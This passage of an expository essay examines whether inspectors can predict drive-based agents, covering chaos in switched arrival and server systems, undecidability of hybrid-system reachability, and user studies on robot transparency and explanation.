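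The system is chaotic for any number of drives above two. With six equal drives, any of five can come next, all equally often in the long run, and *h* is about 2.3. An error in such an agent may not grow immediately, though, because a small difference between two well-filled reserves stays the same size until one of them is the next to run out.

Rigorous results are harder to get when variables interact in more complicated ways. In *Computer-aided analysis of high-dimensional Glass networks*, Belgacem, Edwards and Farcot (2024) study networks whose variables switch one another sharply on and off. They note that examples in earlier work had at most six variables. Tyrrell's animal, by comparison, had 13 sub-problems.

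### The same parts in reverse

Chase and colleagues paired the chaotic system with a second one whose rules look almost the same. In this second system, called a switched server system, the tanks fill by themselves, and the server empties one completely before moving to the fullest. For an agent, the tanks represent needs that build up, such as tiredness or dirt in the fur, and the agent deals with one need until it is gone.

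Suppose each need grows at a rate of 1/3 and the agent reduces one need at a time at a rate of 1, so the total again stays at 1. The agent has just cleared need 1. Need 2 is at *b*, which is more than one half, and need 3 is at 1 − *b*. Clearing need 2 takes 1.5*b* units of time, during which the other two needs each grow by *b*/2. The needs are then *b*/2, 0 and 1 − *b*/2, so an error in *b* leads to an error half as large in needs 1 and 3.

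Starting from *b* = 0.6, the agent clears needs of 0.6, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.675, and the sizes approach two thirds. Two agents that start 0.001 apart differ by about a millionth after ten switches. The order is even easier to predict, because an inspector only has to know which need was larger at the start. After the agent clears need 2, need 3 is at least one half, because 1 − *b*/2 can't be less, so the agent clears it next. The same reasoning applies at each later switch, so the order 2, 3, 1 repeats forever.

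An inspector can see as much in one system as in the other, because both have three numbers, constant rates and one selection rule. *Switched flow systems* (Blank and Bunimovich, 2018) shows that the paths of the second are paths of the first run backwards. One can be forecast about ten switches ahead and the other without limit. So the forecast horizon here depends on whether the rule enlarges or shrinks small differences, not on how much an inspector can see.

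The order can be more elaborate when an agent weights its needs unequally, possibly with weights that depend on what it has just done. In a simulation in *Switched server systems whose parameters are normal numbers in base 4* (do Amaral Antunes, Bugeaud and Pires, 2021), the system settled into the order 1, 2, 1, 3, with every other visit going to need 1. *A switched server system semiconjugate to a minimal interval exchange* (Fernandes and Pires, 2019) explains that for almost all weights, every run with three tanks approaches one of a finite number of cycles. "Almost all" means that weights drawn at random would have zero chance of being an exception. *Multi-dimensional piecewise contractions are asymptotically periodic* (Gaivão and Pires, 2024) extends this kind of result to any number of variables, for rules that bring states closer together except where the rule jumps.

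### A server that never repeats itself

Fernandes and Pires constructed an exception. After clearing need 1, the agent weights need 3 about 0.214 times as heavily as need 2. After need 2, it weights need 1 about 4.04 times as heavily as need 3, and after need 3, it weights need 2 about 1.43 times as heavily as need 1. With the exact values of these ratios, the agent never settles into a cycle, wherever it starts.

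This agent is still much more predictable than the one in the switched arrival system. Fernandes and Pires calculated that needs 1, 2 and 3 get 34.44, 41.82 and 23.72 per cent of the visits. Gaivão and Pires report that, in one-dimensional systems of this kind, the number of different sequences of *n* consecutive choices in a run grows at most in proportion to *n*. In the chaotic switched arrival system, the number is 2ⁿ, which passes a million at *n* = 20.

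The general theorem covers almost all weights but doesn't identify any of them, so a designer can't use it to check whether a given set is an exception. Do Amaral Antunes and colleagues noted this and therefore proved periodicity for explicit weights, including all cases in which the points where the agent changes its choice are rational numbers. These switching points are always rational when the ratios between the weights are rational. Every number in a program's ordinary number format is rational, so a program with three equally growing needs can't contain a true exception if it does the remaining arithmetic exactly. Its cycle could still be very long.

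### Ties

A forecast can fail when two needs are nearly tied, even if its errors have been shrinking. Suppose needs 2 and 3 stand at 0.5001 and 0.4999 in one run, and at 0.4999 and 0.5001 in another. In the first run, the agent clears need 2, which leaves the three needs at about 0.25, 0 and 0.75. In the second, it clears need 3, which leaves them at about 0.25, 0.75 and 0. In a single switch, the gap between the runs in each of needs 2 and 3 has grown from 0.0002 to about 0.75.

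Collins's *Chaotic Dynamics in Hybrid Systems* treats such jumps as the main difference between smooth systems and hybrid systems, which change continuously between sudden switches. In a smooth system, an inspector can make the prediction error at any fixed future time as small as desired by measuring the starting state more accurately. At an exact tie in a hybrid system, no measurement is accurate enough, because even the closest starting points can lead to outcomes that are far apart. With equal weights, this problem arises only once in the switched server system, at its first choice.

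In the switched arrival system, a near-tie causes dithering. If drive 2 starts at 0.499, it runs out just before drive 3 does, leaving reserves of 0.998, 0 and 0.002. The agent then alternates between drives 2 and 3, making five more switches in less than 0.2 units of time. At an exact tie, both reserves reach zero together and the model cannot continue, because it requires infinitely many switches in no time.

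Collins describes a repair that uses thresholds. The agent prefers to serve its drives in the order 1, 2, 3, and moves on to the next one as soon as that drive's reserve falls below a set level, before it is empty. This avoids the deadlock and prevents long alternations between two drives, so some orders of service can no longer occur.

Thresholds can also change how predictable the system is. In *Dynamics of switched arrival systems with thresholds*, Horn and Ramadge (1993) put upper and lower limits on three tanks and found a range of behaviour between chaotic and periodic. In *A topological analysis of a family of dynamical systems*, Horn and Ramadge (1997) studied a related family of rules that is chaotic at one extreme and periodic at the other. Blank and Bunimovich proved that a system with equal drains stays chaotic if the thresholds don't alter which drives can follow which. They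 also constructed a chaotic system with other rates in which adding an arbitrarily small threshold produces a stable cycle. A designer therefore can't assume that a small safety margin has a small effect on the order in which drives are served.

### Chaos that survives retuning

In many smooth systems, a slight change of settings can replace chaos with a stable cycle. Collins explains that hybrid systems can have robust chaos, which persists throughout a range of settings. His simplest example repeats one calculation on a number *x*:

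- if *x* is zero or less, the next value is ε + *ax*
- if *x* is greater than zero, the next value is ε − *bx*

When *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 1.5, *x* settles at −0.05 if ε = −0.01 but varies chaotically between −0.005 and 0.01 if ε = 0.01. The chaos persists under small changes to *a* and *b* and for every other positive ε. The range of *x* is proportional to ε, however, so chaos that appears suddenly may be too small to matter at first.

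The switched arrival system is also robust in this sense, since errors grow at any drain rates. This growth also makes the system easy to steer. Katzorke and Pikovsky assigned a fixed penalty to each switch and looked for the order with the lowest total penalty. With equal drains, the best order is to serve the three drives in turn, with reserves of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 at every switch. The agent then switches once per unit of time instead of once every 0.75 units.

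Without correction, the agent would drift off this cycle. Katzorke and Pikovsky keep it there by switching slightly before or after a reserve runs out. Suppose that when the agent starts serving drive 1, drive 2's reserve is 0.003 above its value on the cycle, 1/3. If the agent turns to drive 2 when that reserve has fallen to 0.004, instead of waiting for zero, all the reserves are exactly back on the cycle at the following switch. An inspector who knows the correction is running can predict the order indefinitely, although the uncorrected rule is chaotic.

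### Noise, walking and whole steps

Real agents have noise, which limits prediction much more in the switched arrival system than in the switched server system. In the switched arrival system, a random disturbance of 0.001 doubles at each switch like any other error, so even a perfect initial reading lets us predict only about ten switches ahead. In the switched server system, each disturbance halves at every later switch, so disturbances of up to 0.001 per switch never add up to more than 0.002 and can alter the order only near a tie.

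MacPhee, Menshikov and colleagues (2006) proved a stronger result in *Periodicity in the transient regime of exhaustive polling systems*. They studied a server that clears three queues one at a time, with random arrivals and service times. For almost all switching thresholds, the order of visits becomes periodic despite the randomness, and the same system without randomness has at most four cycles. For an uncountable set of exceptional thresholds, the system without randomness has some runs that never become periodic.

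Their result is for an overloaded server, whose queues grow without limit. The noise probably stops mattering because random fluctuations become small compared with the queues. An agent whose needs grew like this would die. If the agent had time to spare, its needs would keep returning to low levels, where a single random increase can decide what it does next. If the agent picks its next need at random, with a fixed chance for each, the order is unpredictable, but Blank and Bunimovich show that its long-run statistics are still unique.

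Walking departs further from the model, in which the server switches instantly. MacPhee and colleagues also set switching times to zero. The food-and-water agent needed ten steps to change drives, and all its reserves fell on the way. A walk of fixed length takes the same amount off each reserve in two neighbouring runs, so it doesn't reduce the difference between them. But the total of the reserves is no longer constant. In a short service, the agent gains less than it loses on the walk. To make up the loss, it must restore a reserve faster than all the reserves together drain.

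An agent that restores reserves this fast will sometimes fill one completely and have to stop. This can reduce how long earlier errors affect the prediction, because two agents that fill the same reserve leave with the same amount, whatever they had before. The switched arrival system has no such limit, so it is probably harder to predict than an agent that eats until it is full.

Simulated agents also act in whole steps, which weakens the chaos. Katzorke and Pikovsky changed their model so that the server could switch only at whole time steps. When the drain rates were fractions such as 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, every run ended in a cycle, and a small change in the starting levels usually did not change the switching order. The model had several possible cycles, and it had more when the tanks held more.

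With irrational rates, the runs never repeated, but errors didn't double. Two neighbouring runs stayed the same distance apart until one switched a step earlier than the other. Katzorke and Pikovsky estimate that the time until this happens is inversely proportional to the initial difference. An inspector who measures a thousand times more accurately can therefore expect the forecast to hold about a thousand times longer. In the continuous system, the same improvement would extend the forecast by only ten switches. Once the runs differ by more than one step's worth of change, errors should begin to double.

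The hunger-and-thirst agent's deficits are whole numbers, so an inspector can read them exactly. An agent with finitely many possible states and no outside disturbances must also repeat itself eventually. That may not help an observer much because, as Collins notes, a very long cycle is in practice impossible to tell from chaos.

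## Can a procedure decide what a fully specified agent will ever do?

An inspector who knows every number in an agent exactly can run the rules forward to find out what the agent does at step 1,000 or step 1,000,000. But running the rules can't always settle whether the agent will ever do something, such as let its thirst reach a lethal 100. If thirst reaches 100 at step 40,000, the inspector will see it. If it never does, the run continues, and the inspector may never reach a step at which it is safe to stop and answer "never".

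The reachability problem is to determine whether an agent with given rules and starting values will ever enter a particular state or set of states. As *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Krishna and Trivedi, 2015) explains, a problem like this is decidable if some computer program always terminates with the correct answer. Reachability is decidable for an agent with finitely many states and no outside disturbances, because the inspector can stop as soon as a state repeats. It becomes difficult to decide when the agent has variables that can take any fractional value.

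Some of the interest in this question came from robotics. In *Amir Pnueli and the Dawn of Hybrid Systems*, Maler (2010) recalls finding reports by Rodney Brooks, who advocated building robots out of simple interacting behaviours. Maler asked Pnueli, his former doctoral supervisor, how anyone could verify that "these creatures" behaved correctly. They wrote a research proposal called "Systematic Development of Robots", which was not funded, and later worked on much simpler mathematical systems.

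### Fixed rates in every region

Asarin, Maler and Pnueli (1995), in *Reachability Analysis of Dynamical Systems having Piecewise-Constant Derivatives*, studied systems whose space of possible values is divided into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, every variable changes at a fixed rate, so a path through the space consists of straight segments and can bend only at the boundaries between regions. All the numbers in the description are rational, so an inspector can calculate each segment exactly. Their example is a network of tanks in which each combination of open and closed valves makes every tank fill or drain at a constant rate.

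An agent with two drives can work in the same way. The table shows hunger and thirst relative to their targets, so a negative value means the agent has had more than it needs.

| Hunger | Thirst | Behaviour | Change in hunger | Change in thirst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Zero or positive | Eats | −1 | +½ |
| Zero or negative | Positive | Eats and drinks | −1 | −1 |
| Negative | Zero or negative | Drinks | +1 | −1 |
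| Zero or positive | Negative | Rests | +1 | +1 |

Suppose the agent starts with hunger at 8 and thirst at 0. It eats until hunger is at 0, by which time thirst has risen to 4. It then eats and drinks until hunger is at −4 and thirst is at 0, drinks until hunger is at 0 and thirst is at −4, and rests until hunger is at 4 and thirst is at 0. The round takes 20 units of time and halves the agent's hunger. The rates come from a halving device that Asarin and Maler describe in *Achilles and the Tortoise Climbing Up the Arithmetical Hierarchy*.

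### Why two variables are decidable

With two variables, the space is a plane, and a path in it can't cross itself, because each point has only one direction of travel. Suppose a path crosses the same boundary twice, the second time further to the left. The stretch of path between the two crossings and the piece of boundary between them form a closed loop. The path can't cross its earlier stretch, and paths cross that piece of boundary in only one direction, so the path must then stay on one side of the loop. If it crosses the boundary a third time, that crossing must be further left than the second.

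A path that keeps returning to a boundary can therefore only repeat itself, spiral inwards or spiral outwards. Once it abandons a boundary edge, it never returns to that edge. There are finitely many edges, so a path that keeps crossing them eventually does so in a repeating order.

The rest is arithmetic. Crossing a region turns a position λ on one edge into a position *A*λ + *B* on the next, and a full round of edges has the same form with its own *A* and *B*. If *A* is less than 1, the crossings approach *B*/(1 − *A*). In the example, *A* is ½ and *B* is 0, so hunger at the start of each round approaches 0. The procedure of Asarin and colleagues uses these limits:

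1. Follow the path from the starting point.
2. When it begins to repeat a cycle of edges, calculate the limit of its crossings on each edge.
3. If a limit lies outside its edge, the path will leave this cycle after finitely many rounds. Follow it until it does, then go back to step 2.
4. If every limit lies within its edge, the cycle is the final one. If the target lies beyond the limit, the answer is no. Otherwise, follow the path until it hits the target or passes it.

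The example agent will never have a hunger of exactly 3 with thirst at 0. Its rounds start with hunger at 8, 4, 2 and so on, which skips 3, so the inspector can rule out that state after two rounds.

### How a path in three dimensions can compute

A third variable lets one stretch of path pass over another, like a road on a bridge, so the argument about loops fails. Asarin and colleagues proved that no procedure can decide reachability for all such systems with three or more variables. They made paths simulate Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers that can run any program, so that a path reaches a certain point exactly when a program halts. A general procedure for reachability would therefore also decide whether any given program ever halts, and no procedure can do that.

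The imitation uses a machine with two stacks, which can do anything a Turing machine can. A stack is a pile of symbols from which the machine can remove only the top one. In simplified form, the construction works like this:

1. Write each stack as a binary fraction, with the top symbol first. The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes binary 0.101, or 0.625.
2. To put a symbol *v* on top, replace the number *x* by (*x* + *v*)/2. Adding a 1 gives 0.8125, which is binary 0.1101.
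3. To remove the top symbol, check whether *x* is at least ½. If it is, the symbol was 1 and the remaining stack is 2*x* − 1. If not, the symbol was 0 and the remaining stack is 2*x*.
4. Build these operations out of regions. A bundle of parallel paths that bends at a slanted boundary becomes narrower or wider, so the right slopes halve or double the number that a path's position represents.
5. Use a further dimension to carry the path from each operation to the next.

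The straightforward version needs four dimensions, and Asarin and colleagues found a way to fit it into three.

Removing a symbol doubles the difference between two nearby numbers, as does each switch of the chaotic three-reserve agent. This doubling ruins a forecast based on a rough reading of the starting value, but if the reading is exact, it reveals the value's digits one by one, and those digits can contain a program and its data.

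If the path reaches its target, a simulation will eventually show it, but no general procedure can confirm in every case that a path never will. Some of these systems can decide questions that no Turing machine can. In the hunger-and-thirst example, the rounds take 20, 10, 5 and so on units of time, so the agent completes infinitely many of them in 40 units. Asarin and Maler use this kind of halving to run an imitated machine faster and faster, so that even an endless computation finishes in a finite time. No robot can switch infinitely often in a finite time, and they point out that ruling out such paths brings back the ordinary kind of undecidability.

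### A hard class can contain easy agents

The theorem concerns a whole class of systems, many of which are easy to analyse. For example, if an agent's thirst falls whenever it is above 60, thirst can't rise from below 60 to 100, however many other variables there are.

Undecidability for a broad class of agents therefore doesn't prove undecidability for a narrower group within it. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) deals with such a group, controllers that repeatedly plan a fixed number of steps ahead. These controllers produce piecewise affine systems, in which each variable's next value is a weighted sum of the current values plus a constant, with different weights and constants in different regions. Earlier work had proved that no procedure can decide whether piecewise affine systems in general always settle down. The question could still have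 been decidable for these controllers, so the proof needed a new construction that starts with a system from an undecidable class and builds a controller to match it. A similar result for drive-based agents would require a way to imitate any machine using only deficits, urgencies and a selection rule.

### The three-reserve agent again

The reserves of the chaotic agent always add up to 1, so two numbers describe them fully. The planar theorem still doesn't apply, because the direction of change also depends on which drive is in control, and paths can cross. But an inspector who looks only at the switches needs just one number, the reserve *a* of the drive the agent has just left. With equal drains, each switch changes *a* to 2*a* if *a* is at most ½, and to 2 − 2*a* otherwise. This rule is a one-dimensional piecewise affine map. To record which drive is which, one can place six copies of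 the interval side by side, one for each combination of the drive in control and the drive just left.

Whether reachability is decidable for all one-dimensional maps of this kind is a well-known open problem. Kurganskyy and Potapov (2015), in *Reachability problems for PAMs*, describe it as open even for maps with two pieces. Boker, Henzinger and Otop (2025), in *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, still list it as open. Their paper revises one from 2015, so the remark may predate 2025, but the problem apparently remained unsolved in late 2026. In two dimensions, reachability is undecidable even for maps with fewer than 800 pieces, according to Bell, Chen and Jackson (2016) in *On the Decidability and Complexity of Problems for Restricted Hierarchical Hybrid Systems*.

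The chaotic agent with equal drains is an easy case, though. Kurganskyy and Potapov proved that reachability is decidable if no prime number divides the numerator of one multiplier and the denominator of another. The multipliers here, 2 and −2, meet this condition. If *a* is a whole number of tenths, then so are 2*a* and 2 − 2*a*. There are only eleven such values from 0 to 1, so the agent must soon repeat one or reach a tie, and the inspector can stop there. The same argument works for any rational starting value, so this agent is decidable even though it is chaotic.

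Unequal drains can be harder. The theorem still covers drains of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, because the reserves can be rescaled to give multipliers of sizes 1, 7/3 and 4. Factors of 3 can build up in the denominator, and once there are enough of them they can't cancel out. The run therefore either repeats or reaches a point after which its denominator never again matches the target's. With drains of 40, 40 and 20 per cent, the multipliers have sizes 3/2, 3/2 and 4. The theorem doesn't apply here, because one switch can add a factor of 2 to the denominator and another can remove it.

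### Easier questions and what they cost

Maler came to think that he and his colleagues had asked the wrong question. In *Reachability in Hybrid Systems*, Asarin and Dang (2019) recall that he had hoped to extend the planar procedure to three dimensions until the undecidability proof ended this hope. In his slides on the theorem, Maler calls the results "rather disappointing" because exact questions proved unanswerable even for systems with trivial motion. He recommends weaker, approximate questions about more realistic systems. His 2014 tutorial, *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, deliberately omits decidability results of this kind.

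His doubt is reasonable for a physical robot, because if the battery gauge is off by a few per cent, the hundredth digit of the reading means nothing. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to most simulated agents either, since they store their numbers in finite memory. But a finite problem can still take far too long to solve. Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016), in *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability for Piecewise Affine Systems*, worked out the cost of several finite versions for continuous maps with at least two variables:

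| Question | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Does one exact start lead to one exact state within *T* steps? | P-complete |
| Does any start in a region lead to the target region within *T* steps? | NP-complete |
| Does every start in a region lead to the target region within *T* steps? | coNP-complete |
| If each step rounds all values to *n* binary places, does any start ever lead to the target region? | PSPACE-complete |

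For the first question, the inspector only has to simulate *T* steps. For the second and third, no known method is fast in every case, because even a small region of starting values can contain a huge number of different runs. To prove this, Bazille and colleagues used the starting values to encode the problem of whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a certain total. Each step reads one digit of the starting value and either adds the next number or skips it. With 50 numbers, the same region contains starting values for about 10¹⁵ possible selections.

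Rounding makes the number of states finite, but that number can still be very large. Three drives with 10 binary places each have about a billion combinations, and with 64 places each, about 10⁵⁸. A PSPACE problem needs only a moderate amount of memory but may take an enormous amount of time. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026) finds the same level of difficulty for robust systems, which are roughly those where a small enough disturbance doesn't change the answer.

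Another approach is to calculate a set that contains every state the agent can reach, and possibly some that it can't. Suppose thirst starts between 46 and 50, rises by 1.8 to 2.2 per step, and the agent always gets to water within 20 steps. Thirst can't exceed 50 + 20 × 2.2 = 94, so the agent is safe whichever route it takes. If the walk can take 25 steps, the calculated maximum is 105, and the inspector can't tell whether the agent is safe, because the highest starting value, the fastest rise and the longest walk might never occur together.

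Asarin and Dang report that such methods can handle linear systems with 200 variables over 1,000 steps within a few minutes. But those systems follow a single rule throughout. Switching between rules can split the set of possible states into many pieces, and Asarin and Dang still consider hybrid systems difficult to verify fully.

Designers can also stay within a class that is known to be decidable. Krishna and Trivedi's examples include timed automata, whose variables are all clocks running at the same speed. In the class studied by Bell and colleagues, variables stay within fixed limits, never jump, and change only at rates of −1, 0 or 1. Every switch depends on comparing individual variables with constants. Reachability in this class is decidable for any number of variables, and deciding it takes only a moderate amount of memory, though the problem is coNP-hard even with three variables.

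An agent that starts drinking at a thirst of 80 and stops at 20 could belong to this class. A winner-take-all agent generally couldn't, because it compares its drives with each other. Even with only two variables, allowing either such comparisons or arbitrary constant rates makes the problem as hard as the open problem about one-dimensional maps.

### When simulation is the only way

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau defined a system's large-scale behaviour as weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules and the outside conditions, but only by simulation. One of his examples comes from the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. A certain pattern of five live cells takes 1,103 steps to settle down, and the way to find that out is to run it. By contrast, the hunger-and-thirst agent's long-run share of eating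 isn't weakly emergent, because a short calculation gives one tenth.

But simulating an agent is a way of predicting it. If the agent takes one step per second and a computer can simulate a million steps per second, one second of computing lets the inspector see more than eleven days ahead. Bedau's definition allows this because it requires the behaviour to be derivable. So weakly emergent behaviour can be predictable in the ordinary sense, but predicting it takes at least as many steps as the agent takes.

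It is also hard to be sure that no shortcut exists. With equal drains, a formula gives part of the chaotic three-reserve agent's behaviour, even though its order of service looks like a good example of weak emergence. If a waiting reserve starts at *a*, then after *n* switches the drive the agent has just left has a reserve equal to the distance from 2ⁿ*a* to the nearest even number. For *a* = 0.3 and ten switches, 2ⁿ*a* is 307.2 and the nearest even number is 308, so the reserve is 0.8. A computer that keeps only remainders can calculate this reserve for the millionth switch with a few dozen multiplications. The formula doesn't identify which drive has that reserve, so finding the order of service might still require simulation.

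The distinction between simulating and deriving is also blurry. Asarin and colleagues' procedure for planar systems first simulates the path, then calculates the limit of infinitely many further rounds.

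## How well do people predict an agent whose drives they can see?

A computer can predict a drive-based agent by running its rules, but a person watching the agent usually has only a display and a few seconds to think. In the main experiments that showed people a robot's drives, researchers asked them to explain its behaviour rather than predict it. Researchers have tested prediction with game-playing programs, price formulas and simple classifiers, which only partly resemble drive-based agents.

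### A robot with six drives on display

R5 is a small tracked robot that searches for people, as a rescue robot might after a building collapse. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, gave it six drives, listed here from highest to lowest priority. When a drive's conditions hold, it can interrupt any drive below it.

| Drive | When it can take control | What the robot does |
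|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Its priority has risen and an obstacle is close | Shuts down for a fixed time to save battery |
| Protect motors | The motors draw too much current | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving so look | It is moving without scanning ahead | Starts scanning |
| Detect human | Heat near an obstacle might come from a person, and it has moved on since it last found one | Moves and flashes lights to get the person to walk in front of it |
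| Emergency avoid | A corner sensor detects something close | Backs up and turns |
| Roam | It is awake | Drives around obstacles |

Sleep is the only drive whose priority changes. Its priority starts very low and rises steadily until R5 has slept. R5 can fall asleep only near an obstacle, because somebody might trip over it in the middle of the floor, and it stays awake while checking for a person. Someone who knows how fast the priority rises could calculate the earliest time of the next nap, but the actual time also depends on where R5 goes and whom it meets.

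Wortham and colleagues used a program that draws the drives as a diagram and lights up each one as the robot uses it. In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 online, 23 of them with the display and 22 without. They described in their own words what the robot's task was, why its lights flashed and what the person in the video was doing. A researcher marked the answers without knowing which video each person had seen. In the second experiment, 55 visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself for at least three minutes, with the display on for some periods and off for others.

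| | Online, no display | Online, display | In person, no display | In person, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of account (out of 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Thought the robot was "thinking" | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Said they understood its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |

The gains in accuracy are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0065 online and 0.0013 in person). But viewers could read the labels on the diagram, and someone who sees "Detect Human" light up can name the robot's task without understanding how it chooses between drives. Even with these labels, viewers got little more than half the marks. Their scores also varied more than those of people without the display, which suggests the display helped some viewers much more than others. One participant with a technical degree wondered whether R5 was making a 3D map so it could throw something into a bucket.

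The sleep drive was especially hard to spot. It lit up on the display every time R5 stopped with its lights off. But when the online questionnaire asked why the robot stopped every so often, only one person who had seen the display mentioned sleep. The question was ambiguous because R5 also stops to look around, so Wortham and colleagues left it out of the online scores. They reworded it for the visitors in Bristol, and six of the 55 answered correctly.

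Wortham and colleagues had expected the display to make people less likely to describe R5 in human terms. Instead, online viewers who saw the display were more likely to believe the robot was thinking, but this result was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the smaller rise in Bristol could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people regard moving around a room as easy and are surprised to see how many steps it takes. The display made no significant difference to how intelligent people thought R5 was.

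None of the questions was about what R5 would do next. Explaining past behaviour is generally easier than predicting future behaviour, because the outcome is already known. The designers of the rescue robot, for example, worked out why it had dithered by watching the videos afterwards.

### Spoken drives and drives on a phone

A screen isn't always practical, so in *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had the robot announce its choices of behaviour aloud. This improved people's understanding about as much as the display had. *Using Other Minds*, Wortham's doctoral thesis on the whole series of experiments, reports that accuracy never exceeded 59 per cent, with or without such aids. People who watched a talking robot on video were much more confident that they understood it, and Wortham suggests that talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones.

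The thesis also reports that people gave more accurate accounts of R5 when it wore a simple bee-like cover, perhaps because they watched it more closely. But the cover also drew their attention away from the aids, which then improved accuracy less.

Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested a phone app that shows the robot's drives next to it in the camera image. About half of the 45 participants used the app. (One passage of the paper swaps the two groups, but the tables and most of the discussion agree on which was which.) The app users rated R5 as more alive, more lively and friendlier than the others did. Seventeen of 20 app users said they would trust a robot like it in their home, compared with 11 of 20 of the others. The app made no difference to how many people thought the robot was thinking.

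Rotsidis and colleagues conclude that the app improved understanding, but they didn't score the answers about what R5 was doing. They print a random selection, in which several app users mention sensors or detecting humans. However, one person in each group thought the robot occasionally took pictures, although it has no camera. So the study is better evidence about trust than about understanding. They also write that such a display can help users forecast some of a system's actions, but they didn't ask anyone for a forecast.

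### Predicting a game-playing program

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked people to predict an agent's choices. The agent was a program that had learned by trial and error to play a simple war game. At each of 14 decisions, it had to attack one of four areas of a map. For each area, it estimated six kinds of future reward or penalty, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or for damaging a friendly one, and it chose the area with the highest total. The researchers could show these estimates as bars, a technique called reward decomposition.

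For example, attacking a fort might have an expected gain of 120 points for damage to enemies and an expected loss of 50 for damage to friends, while attacking a tank has an expected gain of 90 and loss of 5. The totals are 70 and 85, so the program attacks the tank, although the fort has the longest bar. Anyone who can see the bars for the current decision can predict the choice by adding them up.

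The participants had a harder task because they had to predict the attack from the map before seeing what the program did and why. They could therefore use the bars only to learn how to predict later decisions. None of the 124 participants had taken a course in AI. One group saw the bars, one saw saliency maps (which highlight the parts of the game that most affected the estimates), one saw both, and one saw neither.

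At the end, participants who had seen the bars gave significantly better descriptions of how the program worked than those who hadn't, and the group with both kinds of explanation did significantly better than the group with neither. Only eight people noticed that the program predicted penalties for harming friends even when it attacked enemies, and all eight had seen the bars.

Their predictions did not improve in the same way. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and no group got better over the 14 decisions. At four decisions, at least three-quarters of the people without any explanation predicted correctly. At two others, the program attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, and no group did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. At one of these two, everyone in the group with only the bars was wrong.

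At three more decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. At one of them, a participant without explanations correctly assumed that the program would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both tried to consider the program's own health, the enemies' health and which objects were friendly, and predicted wrongly. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

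Anderson and colleagues don't compare overall prediction scores, because they think averaging over such different situations hides the effects. They also concede that 14 decisions may have been too few to learn from. But the experiment shows that people can get better at describing an agent without becoming reliably better at predicting it. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), an earlier study of a program that plays Pac-Man, found that saliency maps were no more useful for prediction than plain screenshots.

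### A formula on the screen

Someone inspecting the hunger-and-thirst agent can see the current numbers and the rule when making a forecast. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested people in a similar position in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Their model was a formula for apartment prices, not an agent. One version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant. The other used these two features and six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its results. All of them saw the same apartments and the same rounded prices.

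In the first two experiments, participants guessed the price the model would give each new apartment. Those who could see the two-feature formula guessed best. For an apartment with two bathrooms and 800 square feet, their formula gave $700,000 + $800,000 = $1.5 million, plus the constant. Those who could see the eight-feature formula guessed worst, worse even than people who had seen only examples of that model's prices. They had all the information they needed on the screen, but they probably got lost in the eight-term calculation or took shortcuts.

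This is encouraging for predicting an agent with two drives and simple urgencies, but less so for Tyrrell's animal, which has 13 sub-problems. The comparison is imperfect because the formula adds its terms, while a winner-take-all agent compares its urgencies. Someone watching eight urgencies may only need to find the largest. But when each urgency depends on a deficit, a cue and a hormone level, they have to calculate all eight before comparing them.

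Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people could correct the model when it was badly wrong. They included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula overpriced because it counts every bathroom in full. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the formula stayed closer to this excessive price than those who couldn't. They seem to have paid so much attention to the formula that they missed how unusual the apartment was.

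The effect did not appear in the third experiment, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. It reappeared in the fourth, but essentially disappeared when participants received a warning about the unusual combination of rooms. Someone monitoring a robot might make a similar mistake by watching its gauges and not noticing that something has blocked the charger. A warning about unusual situations might then be more useful than another gauge.

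### Prediction with a simple rule

People can find even a one-line rule difficult if they have to discover it from explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 200 participants saw wavy lines that a simulated AI had put into class A or class B. Each line contained an added peak (class A) or valley (class B), hidden among random bumps of similar size. A coloured band marked where to look, but participants had to work out what mattered there. They practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it.

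Baer and colleagues moved the band so that it covered all or only part of the right stretch of the line:

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give a score of 50 per cent. With a fully correct band, some participants predicted very well while others stayed close to chance, so few scored near the average of 69 per cent. At 70 and 55 per cent overlap, nobody scored above 75 per cent. A perfect score may have been impossible, because the random bumps sometimes disguised the peak or valley.

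Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. In Anderson's experiment, people's descriptions improved, but their predictions didn't reliably improve. A high score on a questionnaire like the one about R5 therefore can't replace a test of prediction. Participants' own ratings weren't a good substitute either, since they were related to accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

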